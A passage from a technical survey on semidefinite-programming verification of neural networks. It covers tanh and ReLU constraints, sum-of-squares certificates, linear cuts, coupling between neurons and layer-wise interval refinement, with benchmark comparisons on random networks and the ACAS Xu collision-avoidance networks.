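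Using two sectors per neuron also doubles the number of sector inequalities, so the semidefinite program takes longer to solve. The extra time is hardest to justify on short intervals, where a single sector is already close to the curve. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, therefore recommend a single sector based on interval propagation as a tight option, and two overlapping sectors as a possible improvement when the intervals are large.

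Slope restrictions on pairs of neurons also add information, and local slope bounds can tighten them. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave them out of their 2023 method because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. The pairs also connect distant layers, which would prevent the solver from splitting the problem into smaller parts.

### Fitting quadratic inequalities to the graph

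Sectors, offset sectors and output bounds are all special cases of a general quadratic inequality in v and w:

q(v, w) = c₁v² + c₂w² + c₃vw + c₄v + c₅w + c₆ ≥ 0.

The sector [α, β] through the origin, for example, has coefficients c₁ = −αβ, c₂ = −1 and c₃ = α + β, and the others are zero. Khalife and colleagues choose all six coefficients by optimization, so the boundary of the allowed region can be a curve instead of a pair of lines.

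Their program uses three groups of sample points. Local samples lie on the part of the graph where the inequality should be tight. Global samples cover the whole graph and discourage violations elsewhere. Exterior samples lie off the graph, in places that the inequality should exclude. With a margin γ > 0, the program asks for

- q ≥ γ at every sample on the graph, and
- q ≤ −γ at every exterior sample.

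It allows violations and minimizes their weighted sum plus a small penalty on the size of the coefficients. This is a convex quadratic program whose size is proportional to the number of samples.

For tanh, Khalife and colleagues work on the domain [−20, 20] with 5,000 global samples. They fit four inequalities on overlapping parts of the left half. The two fitted on [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] bound the curve from above, and the two fitted on [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] bound it from below. Because tanh is odd, reflecting these through the origin gives four more. The ninth constraint, 1 − w² ≥ 0, needs no fitting.

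A fitted inequality holds at the samples, at best, and could fail between them. Khalife and colleagues therefore prove each one with a sum-of-squares certificate. Suppose that polynomial inequalities gⱼ ≥ 0 describe a set. The certificate is an identity

q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …,

in which every σ is a sum of squared polynomials. All terms on the right are nonnegative on the set, so q is too. To prove that 1 − v² ≥ 0 for v between 0 and 1, for instance, one can take g = v(1 − v) and write 1 − v² = (1 − v)² + 2v(1 − v). A small semidefinite program searches for such an identity.

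Polynomials cannot describe the graph of tanh exactly, so the proof covers a thin band around it. Khalife and colleagues divide [−20, 20] into ten pieces. On the two outer pieces, beyond ±6, tanh differs from ±1 by less than 0.00002, so they approximate it by a constant. On the other eight, they use polynomials of degree seven. A bound on the approximation error, including the error from rounding the coefficients, sets the width of the band. If an inequality holds throughout the bands on all ten pieces, it holds on the graph. They also verified the constraints with Frama-C, a program-verification tool whose proofs can account for floating-point rounding errors.

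*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) avoids the approximation by changing the activation function. The paper constructs functions that resemble tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but have graphs that polynomial equalities and inequalities describe exactly. The description is exact only for networks that use these substitute functions, so analyzing a network already trained with tanh still requires an enclosure of the tanh curve.

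The method of Khalife and colleagues needs interval propagation only to show that every pre-activation stays within [−20, 20], a smaller role than it has for local sectors. The same nine constraints then apply to every neuron, although the solver chooses each neuron's multipliers separately. If the network or the input set changes, the analyst does not have to refit or reverify the constraints as long as the intervals stay within that range.

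*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) instead approximates tanh by a quadratic function on a given interval [l, u]. To bound the error, the method samples the difference between the two functions at evenly spaced points and uses bounds on its derivative to limit how much it can change between samples. For example, if the difference has a slope of at most 1, samples 0.002 apart give its maximum and minimum values to within 0.001, the precision used in the experiments. The quadratic can fit tanh closely on a short interval, but each new interval needs its own error bound.

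The fixed family uses the same nine constraints for every pre-activation range, even when a neuron's pre-activation stays within ±0.1 and the local sector [0.997, 1] is almost exact. An analyst can add bounds on each neuron's pre-activation and output to the semidefinite program, but this requires more multipliers.

### The benchmark on random networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the tanh constraints on networks with random weights, two outputs and all inputs between −1 and 1. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64), which gave 27 architectures. They averaged the results over 100 networks for each architecture. For every network, they used interval propagation to confirm that the pre-activations stayed within [−20, 20].

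To measure the effect of the fitted constraints, they replaced them with two generic ones, the global sector [0, 1] and 1 − w² ≥ 0, and solved the same semidefinite program. The resulting output intervals were 38.7 to 94.8 per cent wider, depending on the architecture, and the difference generally grew with the number of layers.

They also ran α-CROWN with 20 optimization steps and two MATLAB toolboxes, NNV and CORA. NNV encloses the reachable values of each layer in star sets, which are linear images of polytopes, while CORA uses zonotopes, which are linear images of cubes. The table shows how much wider the output intervals were than those from the fitted constraints, with a minus sign meaning narrower. "6 × 64" means six hidden layers of 64 neurons. The last two columns give average times per network.

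| Network | Generic constraints | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA | Time, fitted | Time, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, 2 × 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | −1.5% | +15.8% | 0.59 s | 0.36 s |
| 10 inputs, 6 × 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | −24.5% | +10.7% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s |
| 10 inputs, 2 × 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +2.0% | +25.1% | 10.8 s | 1.28 s |
| 10 inputs, 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +10.1% | +22.4% | 301 s | 14.6 s |
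| 40 inputs, 2 × 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +2.6% | +15.7% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s |
| 40 inputs, 6 × 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | −13.8% | +10.0% | 6.29 s | 0.84 s |
| 40 inputs, 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +18.7% | +22.7% | 17.7 s | 2.55 s |
| 40 inputs, 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +24.8% | +29.1% | 378 s | 17.6 s |

Across all 27 architectures, NNV's intervals were 35.5 to 103.8 per cent wider than those from the fitted constraints, and CORA's were 10.0 to 36.4 per cent wider. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were on average 7.9 per cent narrower than those from the fitted constraints, and up to 24.5 per cent narrower in networks with six layers. With 64 neurons per layer, they were wider for every depth and number of inputs, by up to 26.6 per cent. Khalife and colleagues relate this to the known loss of precision of linear bounds in wide networks. α-CROWN may do better in narrow, deep networks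 because it adapts its linear bounds to each neuron's interval, while the fitted constraints are the same for all neurons.

The generic constraints gave wider intervals than α-CROWN and CORA for all eight architectures in the table. A semidefinite program with poor constraints can therefore give looser bounds than methods that need much less computation.

The fitted constraints also slow the analysis. They need nine multipliers per neuron instead of two, and the generic version took between 40 and 95 per cent less time. On the largest networks, the analysis averaged 378 seconds with fitted constraints and 17.6 seconds with generic ones. NNV took 22.3 seconds and α-CROWN 21.7 seconds on those networks, although α-CROWN ran on a GPU and the others on a desktop processor.

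CORA took at most 0.13 seconds. Zonotope methods can enclose tanh without searching for tangent points, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains for DeepZ, another zonotope verifier.

The benchmark does not include local sectors with slopes computed from each neuron's interval. Such sectors might achieve part of the improvement of 38.7 to 94.8 per cent with less computation, since a local sector replaces the global one without adding a multiplier. The size of that part depends on the intervals. For a neuron with an interval close to ±20, the lower slope bound is only about 0.05, so a local sector would improve little on the global one.

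Khalife and colleagues compare fitted constraints with a local sector in an example without a neural network, a car suspension whose actuator saturates at 100 newtons. For each analysis, they computed the smallest ellipsoid of states that they could prove the system never leaves. The ellipsoid from the fitted constraints lay inside the one from the locally tightened sector. They also expressed the saturation differently in the two analyses, so the choice of constraints may not explain the whole difference.

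They then applied the tanh constraints to a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. They bounded the outputs in 360 directions, solving one semidefinite program for each. The bounds were on average 6.4 per cent tighter than NNV's and 1.2 per cent tighter than α-CROWN's. The whole calculation took 28.5 seconds, compared with 18.6 for NNV, 3.6 for α-CROWN and 0.19 for CORA. The improvement over α-CROWN was much smaller here than on the random networks with 40 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, where α-CROWN's intervals were 18.7 per cent wider.

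## ReLU networks: active, inactive and unstable neurons

Moving both ends of the interval inwards narrows the sector for tanh, but for ReLU the sector through the origin either collapses to a single line or does not change. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the neuron is linear over the input set and the analyst can remove it from the program. If the interval contains zero, the analyst has to use the endpoints in other ways, by adding constraints or centring the sector elsewhere.

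### What a known sign changes

The exact description of ReLU given earlier consists of three constraints:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w(w − v) = 0.

The equality places the pair on one of the lines w = 0 and w = v, and the inequalities exclude the half of each line that is not on the graph. In the semidefinite program, the neuron contributes the terms ηw, ν(w − v) and λw(v − w), where η and ν must be nonnegative and λ may take either sign.

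Once the sign of v is known, one of the inequalities also becomes an equality, and its multiplier may take either sign too.

| Neuron | Interval [l, u] | Sector | Equality | Multiplier that becomes free in sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | l ≥ 0 | [1, 1] | w = v | ν |
| Inactive | u ≤ 0 | [0, 0] | w = 0 | η |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | [0, 1] | none | none |

The change matters even though the original constraints already describe the graph exactly. Take a neuron whose pre-activation lies in [1, 2], so that w − v is always zero. With the exact description and the constraint (v − 1)(2 − v) ≥ 0, the best bound the program can prove is w − v ≤ 1/24. The proof is the identity

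(1/6)(v − 1)(2 − v) + (2/3)w(v − w) + (w − v − 1/24) = −(2/3)(w − v/2 − 3/4)².

If ν may be negative, the choice ν = −1 cancels w − v completely and proves the bound 0.

### Deriving the local constraint

Fazlyab and colleagues collect these changes in a lemma that gives one matrix for all neurons of a ReLU network. The formula in their preprint contains an error, so deriving the matrix is safer than copying it.

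Give each neuron i the sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] from the table. Its contribution to the weighted sum is

λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) + νᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) + ηᵢwᵢ.

The product is zero on the graph for all three kinds of neuron, so λᵢ is always free in sign.

Each pair of neurons contributes one more term. All chords of the ReLU graph have slopes between 0 and 1, which gives

λᵢⱼ(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

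If both neurons are active, then wᵢ − wⱼ = vᵢ − vⱼ, so the second factor is zero. If both are inactive, the first factor is zero. In either case the inequality holds with equality, so λᵢⱼ may take either sign.

To obtain the matrix, expand the products. The first one equals (αᵢ + βᵢ)vᵢwᵢ − αᵢβᵢvᵢ² − wᵢ². The pair terms add up to vᵀTw − wᵀTw, where T is the sum of λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs and eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. Twice the total is a quadratic form in (v, w, 1) whose symmetric matrix Q has the blocks

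- Q₁₁ = −2 diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ)
- Q₁₂ = diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ) + T
- Q₂₂ = −2(diag(λᵢ) + T)
- Q₁₃ = −ν
- Q₂₃ = ν + η
- Q₃₃ = 0.

Here diag(·) is the diagonal matrix with the given entries.

The preprint has Q₂₂ = −2T, without the diagonal term, although its lemma for the global constraints includes it. The omission makes the constraint false. The quadratic form must be nonnegative at every point of the graph, but for one unstable neuron with v = w = 1, λ = −1 and the other multipliers zero, the printed matrix gives −2, while the correct matrix gives 0. A program that used the printed blocks with λ free in sign could certify false claims. With λ restricted to nonnegative values, the printed blocks would be sound but nearly useless, because for an unstable neuron they imply only that vw ≥ 0, which puts no upper limit on w.

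The preprint also uses each neuron's own slopes in Q₁₃, whereas the blocks above use the common slopes 0 and 1. This is sound, but for active neurons it replaces w ≥ 0 with a second copy of w = v, and for inactive neurons it replaces w ≥ v with a second copy of w = 0. The program then omits the sign of v, which the intervals established.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the global blocks with the diagonal term included. They omit the local constraints, which they call weaker than the global ones and more demanding in their assumptions. Local constraints do require more assumptions, since they hold only on the chosen input set, but they are not weaker on that set. For the neuron in [1, 2], the local constraint proves the exact bound, while the global ones do not.

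### Removing neurons with a known sign

The analyst can substitute w = v for active neurons and w = 0 for inactive ones, which removes them from the program, instead of giving them special multipliers. Khalife and colleagues remove an inactive neuron by deleting its row of the weight matrix, its bias, and its column in the next layer's weight matrix. For an active neuron, they replace ReLU with the identity, so its output becomes a linear function of the previous layer.

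For the six-neuron network used earlier to compare propagation methods, the program's matrix has nine rows, one for each input, each neuron and the constant. Interval propagation shows that one first-layer neuron is active and another inactive, and removing both leaves seven rows. Linear propagation also shows that a second-layer neuron is inactive, and removing it leaves six. With three multipliers per neuron and one per pair of neurons, the number of multipliers for the activations falls from 33 to 18 and then to 12.

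Substitution and free multipliers lead to nearly the same proofs. For an active neuron, the sector term is −λ(w − v)². As λ grows, this term outweighs any gain in the other terms from w ≠ v, so the program behaves as if w = v. Substitution imposes the equality directly and avoids very large multipliers, which can cause numerical problems. It also makes the free pair multipliers unnecessary, because the terms for two active or two inactive neurons vanish.

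Removing a neuron also removes the inequality that records its sign. In the example, linear propagation proves that z₁ is never positive, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 3. This inequality still holds after the neuron is removed, and the analyst can keep it as a linear constraint with one multiplier and no extra row.

Substituting for an active neuron also directly links layers that were not adjacent. Replacing w₃ with 0.5x₁ + 3 makes the pre-activation z₁ depend on the input x₁ as well as on the first layer's outputs. Newton and Papachristodoulou speed up their program by splitting it along consecutive layers, and such links can interfere with the split. An analyst who relies on the split may prefer to remove only the inactive neurons and keep the active ones with the equality w = v.

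Wrongly treating a neuron as active or inactive makes the certificate unsound. If a computed bound lies within rounding error of zero, the neuron should stay classified as unstable.

### What an interval adds for an unstable neuron

If an interval contains zero in its interior, it includes negative pre-activations, where w/v = 0, and positive ones, where w/v = 1. The narrowest sector through the origin that contains both is [0, 1]. This sector is the same for [−0.001, 0.001] and [−1000, 1000], whereas tanh has a much narrower sector on the shorter interval because it is almost linear there.

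Shrinking the region of interest may not tighten the sector bounds for a ReLU controller. If the controller has zero biases and the equilibrium is the origin, every first-layer neuron with nonzero weights is unstable on any region around the equilibrium, so its sector stays at [0, 1] however small the region is.

The interval can still enter the program as a constraint on v. Khalife and colleagues use quadratic box constraints for the pre-activation and the output. For an unstable neuron, these are

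(v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0  and  w(u − w) ≥ 0.

The effect of the pre-activation box follows from an identity that holds for all v and w:

(v − l)(u − v) + 4w(v − w) + (2w − v)² = (u + l)v − ul.

The first term is nonnegative and the second is zero on the graph, so the two constraints together prove

2w − v ≤ √((u + l)v − ul).

No choice of multipliers gives a tighter region for (v, w). The dual form of the program, which Azuma and colleagues describe, shows why. It replaces v², vw and w² by independent unknowns V, Z and W, and requires only that the matrix with rows (1, v, w), (v, V, Z) and (w, Z, W) be positive semidefinite. For any pair that satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and the bound above, setting V = (u + l)v − ul and Z = W = w(2w − v) gives a valid matrix, so the program cannot exclude the pair.

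For l = −1, u = 3 and v = 0, the semidefinite program with the pre-activation box gives w ≤ √3/2 ≈ 0.866. The upper line from linear propagation, w ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), gives w ≤ 0.75. This inequality, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v together enclose the ReLU graph in a triangle and are usually called the triangle relaxation. For this neuron, the semidefinite program is therefore looser than the triangle relaxation.

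The curved bound meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends of the interval and rises above it in between by at most (u + l)²/(8(u − l)). This excess is zero when u = −l, as for the two unstable first-layer neurons of the six-neuron network. Relative to the triangle's height, it is largest for neurons that are almost active or almost inactive. On [−0.01, 3], the triangle extends at most 0.01 above the ReLU graph, but the curve rises up to 0.37 above the triangle.

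The output box closes this gap for some neurons. The table gives the largest output that each set of constraints allows at v = 0, where the true output is zero.

| Interval | Pre-activation box | Both boxes | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.750 |
| [−3, 1] | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| [−0.1, 3] | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| [−3, 0.1] | 0.274 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

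If the interval extends further below zero than above it, the two boxes together recover the whole triangle. For [−3, 1], the proof is

(v + 3)(1 − v) + 8w(v − w) + 8w(1 − w) + 4(4w − v − 3) = −(v − 4w + 3)²,

which certifies w ≤ (v + 3)/4. The same calculation for [−1, 3] would need a negative multiplier for the output box, and an inequality does not allow one. In that case the output box adds nothing for a single neuron.

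Leaving it out can loosen the output bound considerably when a neuron is almost always inactive. On [−10, 1], the exact description and the pre-activation box together allow outputs up to 1.68, although the true output never exceeds 1.

### Linear cuts

A simple way to repair the loose cases is to add the triangle's upper line to the program as

u(v − l) − (u − l)w ≥ 0,

with one nonnegative multiplier. An inequality of this kind is a linear cut: all true pairs satisfy it, but it excludes some pairs that the program would otherwise allow. For a single neuron, the allowed region is then the triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph over [l, u]. Any further improvement must come from relations between neurons.

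The line depends on both ends of the interval, so better propagation directly tightens the cut. If a neuron's interval shrinks from [−1, 3] to [−0.2, 3], the line's height at v = 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.19, while the sector through the origin stays the same.

*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that existing cuts had not meaningfully improved accuracy. Its own method first solves the semidefinite program. If the solution does not correspond to a real run of the network, the method uses an auxiliary linear program to construct a cut that excludes it, then solves the semidefinite program again. The gap to the exact answer tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, but each round requires solving another semidefinite program.

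In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) combined linear cuts with a semidefinite program split into smaller constraints, one for each layer. They proved that the combination is tighter than the earlier relaxations they compared it with. Splitting the program also makes it faster to solve, because a solver handles several small matrices faster than one large one.

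Its successor, *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022), generates cuts with the reformulation-linearization technique, which multiplies pairs of linear inequalities. Each product is quadratic in the original variables but linear in the entries of the program's matrix, so it can be added to the program as a linear cut. There are many possible products, and Lan and colleagues add them step by step. The share of cases certified as robust rose from 35 to 70 per cent on handwritten-digit classifiers with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0 to 82 per cent on those with about 10,000. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the contribution of the cuts.

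A single neuron shows why products help. Multiplying w − v ≥ 0 by v − l ≥ 0 gives (w − v)(v − l) ≥ 0. For the interval [−1, 3], where the two boxes failed to recover the triangle, this product succeeds:

(v + 1)(3 − v) + 16w(v − w) + 8(w − v)(v + 1) + 4(4w − 3v − 3) = −(3v − 4w + 3)².

All the multipliers are positive, and the identity certifies w ≤ 3(v + 1)/4, the upper line of the triangle.

### Sectors through another point

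An interval containing zero can narrow a ReLU sector if the sector's lines pass through a point other than the origin. Suppose v* = 1 is the equilibrium value and v lies in [−1, 3]. A chord from (1, 1) to another point on the ReLU graph has slope 1 if v ≥ 0 and slope 1/(1 − v) if v < 0. The slope falls to 0.5 at v = −1, so the offset local sector is [0.5, 1].

In general, the sector is [v*/(v* − l), 1] if v* is positive and [0, u/(u − v*)] if v* is negative. As v* approaches zero, the sector widens to [0, 1]. For a feedback loop with v* = 1, the lower slope is positive, so the certificate no longer has to cover a neuron whose output stays fixed while the state changes.

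Offset sectors are closely related to the products above. For v* = 1 on [−1, 3], the sector inequality is

(w − 0.5v − 0.5)(v − w) = w(v − w) + 0.5(w − v)(v + 1) ≥ 0.

Sixteen times this expression equals the second and third terms of the previous identity, so the offset sector and the pre-activation box are enough to prove the triangle's upper line for this neuron without the other ReLU constraints.

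If the program already contains the equality w(w − v) = 0, any sector with centre v* > 0 adds the same information as the product (w − v)(v − l) ≥ 0, and any sector with centre v* < 0 adds the same information as the output box w(u − w) ≥ 0. An analyst who bounds a network's outputs can therefore include both constraints instead of searching for the best centre.

### Constraints that couple neurons

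Sectors and boxes constrain each neuron separately. The pair constraints need a slope range that holds for every chord between the two neurons' points, which a neuron's own sector does not provide.

An active ReLU neuron has the sector [1, 1], but the chord from its point (1, 1) to an unstable neuron's point (−1, 0) has slope 0.5. For tanh on [−1, 1], the sector through the origin is [0.762, 1], but the chord between v = 0.9 and v = 1 has slope 0.453. Using either sector in a pair constraint would exclude real runs of the network, so Fazlyab and colleagues keep the common range [0, 1] in the matrix T, even when they narrow the sectors of individual neurons.

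The intervals allow a narrower range for some pairs of ReLU neurons. If neuron i is active and neuron j has a negative pre-activation, the slope of the chord is vᵢ/(vᵢ − vⱼ). This increases with both vᵢ and vⱼ, so its extreme values occur at the ends of the intervals. The examples in the table come from the first layer of the six-neuron network.

| Neuron i | Neuron j | Slopes of the chord | Example |
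|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 | – |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | – |
| active | inactive | lᵢ/(lᵢ − lⱼ) to uᵢ/(uᵢ − uⱼ) | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| active | unstable | lᵢ/(lᵢ − lⱼ) to 1 | 0.556 to 1 |
| inactive | unstable | 0 to uⱼ/(uⱼ − uᵢ) | 0 to 0.8 |
| unstable | unstable | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The local constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues uses the first two rows, through the free multipliers, and keeps [0, 1] for all other pairs. This interval cannot be tightened for two unstable neurons, because their pre-activations can both be positive, which gives slope 1, or both negative, which gives slope 0.

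After the analyst removes the active and inactive neurons, only pairs of unstable neurons remain. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, the benefit of pair constraints came from pairs of neurons in different layers, and leaving out all pairs within the same layer did not loosen the bounds. Most of the pair constraints were redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues could not tell in advance which ones would matter.

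For unstable neurons, a stronger coupling uses products instead of slopes. Let rᵢ = wᵢ − vᵢ, which is never negative. The pair constraint then becomes

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) = wᵢrⱼ + wⱼrᵢ − wᵢrᵢ − wⱼrⱼ.

The last two terms are zero on the graph, so the constraint reduces to wᵢrⱼ + wⱼrᵢ ≥ 0. Each of these two products is itself nonnegative, and so are rᵢrⱼ and wᵢwⱼ. A program with a separate multiplier for each product can prove more than a program with a single multiplier for the sum. These product inequalities also don't require the neurons to share a slope range, so they hold for any neuron intervals.

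Khalife and colleagues build such constraints from Noori, Hu, Dullerud and Seiler's complete description of repeated ReLUs. They stack the rᵢ and wᵢ of a group of neurons in one nonnegative vector p and add the constraint pᵀQp ≥ 0. The constraint holds for every copositive matrix Q, meaning one whose quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors. Because copositivity is hard to check, they require Q to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries, a condition that a semidefinite program can handle.

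A single group containing every unstable neuron would still take too much computation, so the method divides the neurons into blocks of limited size. A block can contain consecutive neurons, even from different layers, or neurons from one layer with similar incoming weights. On the ACAS Xu networks, a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, blocks of up to ten neurons made the output intervals 28 to 30 per cent narrower than the exact single-neuron constraints did with the same interval bounds.

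## Refining the intervals layer by layer with the semidefinite program

Semidefinite verifiers usually take the intervals as given. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), for example, assumes lower and upper bounds on all activations before it sets up its program. The program can also compute such bounds itself, because it can bound any linear function of the vector ξ, which contains the outputs of every hidden layer. An analyst can truncate the network after layer i, treat wⁱ as the output, choose a direction a, and search for the smallest d for which the program proves aᵀwⁱ ≤ d. These bounds account for some of the dependence between neurons that interval propagation loses, so they can narrow the constraints for later layers.

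This refinement takes a lot of computation because each bound needs its own semidefinite program. Chiu and colleagues write that this computation prevents verifiers from using the same relaxation for the hidden layers, although tight hidden bounds are critical in deep networks. Khalife and colleagues nevertheless carried out the full procedure on networks with 300 neurons.

### The procedure

1. Run interval propagation through the whole network and remove the neurons whose sign is already known.
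2. At hidden layer i, choose a set of directions a₁, a₂, and so on.
3. For each direction aₖ, solve a semidefinite program for the network up to layer i to find the smallest provable dₖ with aₖᵀwⁱ ≤ dₖ. Together these inequalities describe a polytope Pⁱ, and each one is a facet.
4. For each neuron j in the next layer, minimize and maximize the pre-activation Wⱼw + bⱼ over all w in Pⁱ, where Wⱼ is row j of the next weight matrix. These are two linear programs.
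5. Intersect the result with the neuron's current interval, remove any neuron whose sign is now known, and repeat from step 2 at the next layer.

After the last hidden layer, further semidefinite programs bound the outputs. Khalife and colleagues include the coupling between neurons only in these final programs. For the hidden layers, they use the exact description of each ReLU and the interval constraints, because coupling would slow down the computation for every direction with little improvement.

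The choice of directions determines how much of the dependence between neurons the polytope captures. The positive and negative coordinate axes bound each neuron separately, so they give a box. A linear program over a box gives the same bounds as one step of interval propagation, so these directions help only if the box has become smaller.

Khalife and colleagues therefore add the leading right-singular vectors of the next weight matrix, which are the directions it stretches most. They also suggest sums and differences of two neurons, ±wⱼ ± wₖ. There are many more of these, since a layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs and each pair gives four directions, for a total of 4,900.

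The six-neuron network from the comparison of propagation methods shows the difference. After the removal of its inactive first-layer neuron, the next weight matrix has the rows (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0). They are orthogonal and the first is longer, so the leading right-singular vector points along (1, 1, −1). This is the direction of z₁ = w₁ + w₂ − w₃. Since w₃ = 0.5x₁ + 3, the identity

(3/4)(1 − x₁²) + (1/2)(1 − x₂²) + w₁(v₁ − w₁) + w₂(v₂ − w₂) + (z₁ + 1)
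= −(1/2)(w₁ + w₂ − x₁ − 1)² − (1/2)(w₁ − w₂ − x₂)² − (1/4)(x₁ − 1)²

certifies z₁ ≤ −1. The best multipliers give about −1.09, compared with 1.5 from interval propagation, −0.5 from linear propagation and a true maximum of −1.5. The neuron is therefore inactive.

Bounding along the coordinate axes alone could not have shown this, because the intervals for w₁, w₂ and w₃ are already exact and the linear program over their box gives 1.5 again. Adding the direction w₁ + w₂ would have been enough. The semidefinite program gives an upper bound of about 2.41 on this sum, and w₃ is at least 2.5, so z₁ is at most about −0.09.

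In this example the singular vector happens to be a row of the weight matrix. In general, using all the rows as directions lets a semidefinite program bound each Wⱼw directly, and this bound is at least as tight as the linear program's. The linear program's bound is a sum of facet bounds with nonnegative weights, and the same weighted sum of the facet bounds' certificates is a certificate for Wⱼw. For a next layer of 50 neurons, using the rows takes 100 semidefinite programs, as many as the coordinate axes need for a layer of that size. Khalife and colleagues allow for other families of directions but do not report results for this one.

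### Why every step is sound

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose that all intervals up to layer i contain the true pre-activations for every input in the input set. Interval propagation guarantees this at the start.

- **The semidefinite programs.** All constraints in the program hold on every such run, so the S-procedure argument for output claims also proves aₖᵀwⁱ ≤ dₖ. The vector wⁱ therefore lies in Pⁱ on every run.
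- **The linear programs.** The next pre-activation is a linear function of wⁱ, so it lies between its minimum and maximum over Pⁱ. The polytope may also contain vectors that no run produces, but they can only widen the interval.
- **The intersection.** The old and new intervals both contain the true pre-activation, so their intersection does too.
- **The removal of neurons.** If the new interval does not cross zero, the neuron is active or inactive on every run, so removing it leaves the network's output unchanged.

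The assumption then also holds for layer i + 1. The program for layer i uses only intervals that the analyst established before solving it, so the argument is not circular.

The proof needs multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality, but they don't have to be optimal. An analyst can stop a solver early or leave out directions and still obtain valid intervals. However, numerical solvers usually satisfy the inequality only up to a small tolerance, and an error in one layer can affect all later layers. Khalife and colleagues do not account for floating-point errors in their verification and leave that extension to future work.

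### The ACAS Xu experiment

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a large lookup table that turns sensor measurements into advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. According to *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), there are 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

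Khalife and colleagues bound the outputs over the input set of property φ₁, which *Reluplex* (2017) defines for all 45 networks. In this set, the intruder aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles can each take any value in a full circle, so the set is large in those dimensions. The property requires the clear-of-conflict score, y₁, to be at most 1,500.

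The experiment compares three versions of the semidefinite program. The first combines the exact ReLU constraints with intervals from interval propagation. The second adds coupling in blocks of up to 10 neurons. The third also refines the intervals by polytope propagation, using the coordinate axes and 25 right-singular vectors as directions. The table gives the width of each output interval, averaged over the networks.

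| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU constraints | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| With coupling | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 | 239 s per bound |
| With coupling and polytope propagation | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 258 s per bound, plus the propagation |
| NNV | 332.0 | 255.9 | 268.4 | 308.2 | 305.5 | 5.9 s per network |
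| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 288.4 | 302.5 | 347.2 | 344.1 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 4,454.8 | 4,657.4 | 4,963.8 | 4,799.3 | 0.16 s per network |

The full method gives the narrowest intervals for all five outputs, about a quarter as wide as those from α-CROWN, but it is by far the slowest. The five outputs need ten bounds at 258 seconds each, so the final programs take about 43 minutes per network if run one after another. Propagation takes additional time, and its average solver time per direction rises from 0.03 seconds at the first hidden layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth, although Khalife and colleagues solve the programs within a layer in parallel.

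At the fifth hidden layer, the refined intervals were on average 39.3 per cent narrower than those from interval propagation, and at the sixth they were 61.9 per cent narrower. The improvement grows with depth, as does the overestimate from interval propagation.

The procedure can produce much narrower intervals than those behind the table. Adding directions, such as those for pairs of neurons, reduced the interval widths at the deepest layer by 96 to 98 per cent. The intervals behind the table kept 38 per cent of their original width at that layer, so they were roughly 10 to 19 times as wide. Khalife and colleagues do not report output widths for the richer set of directions, so we do not know how much narrower the output intervals would have been.

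The experiment also doesn't show how close the best output intervals are to the true ranges, since the table contains no exact widths. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* describes a method that computes exact output sets for φ₁ and could provide these widths, though the large input range produces a great many linear pieces.

### Coupling and better intervals

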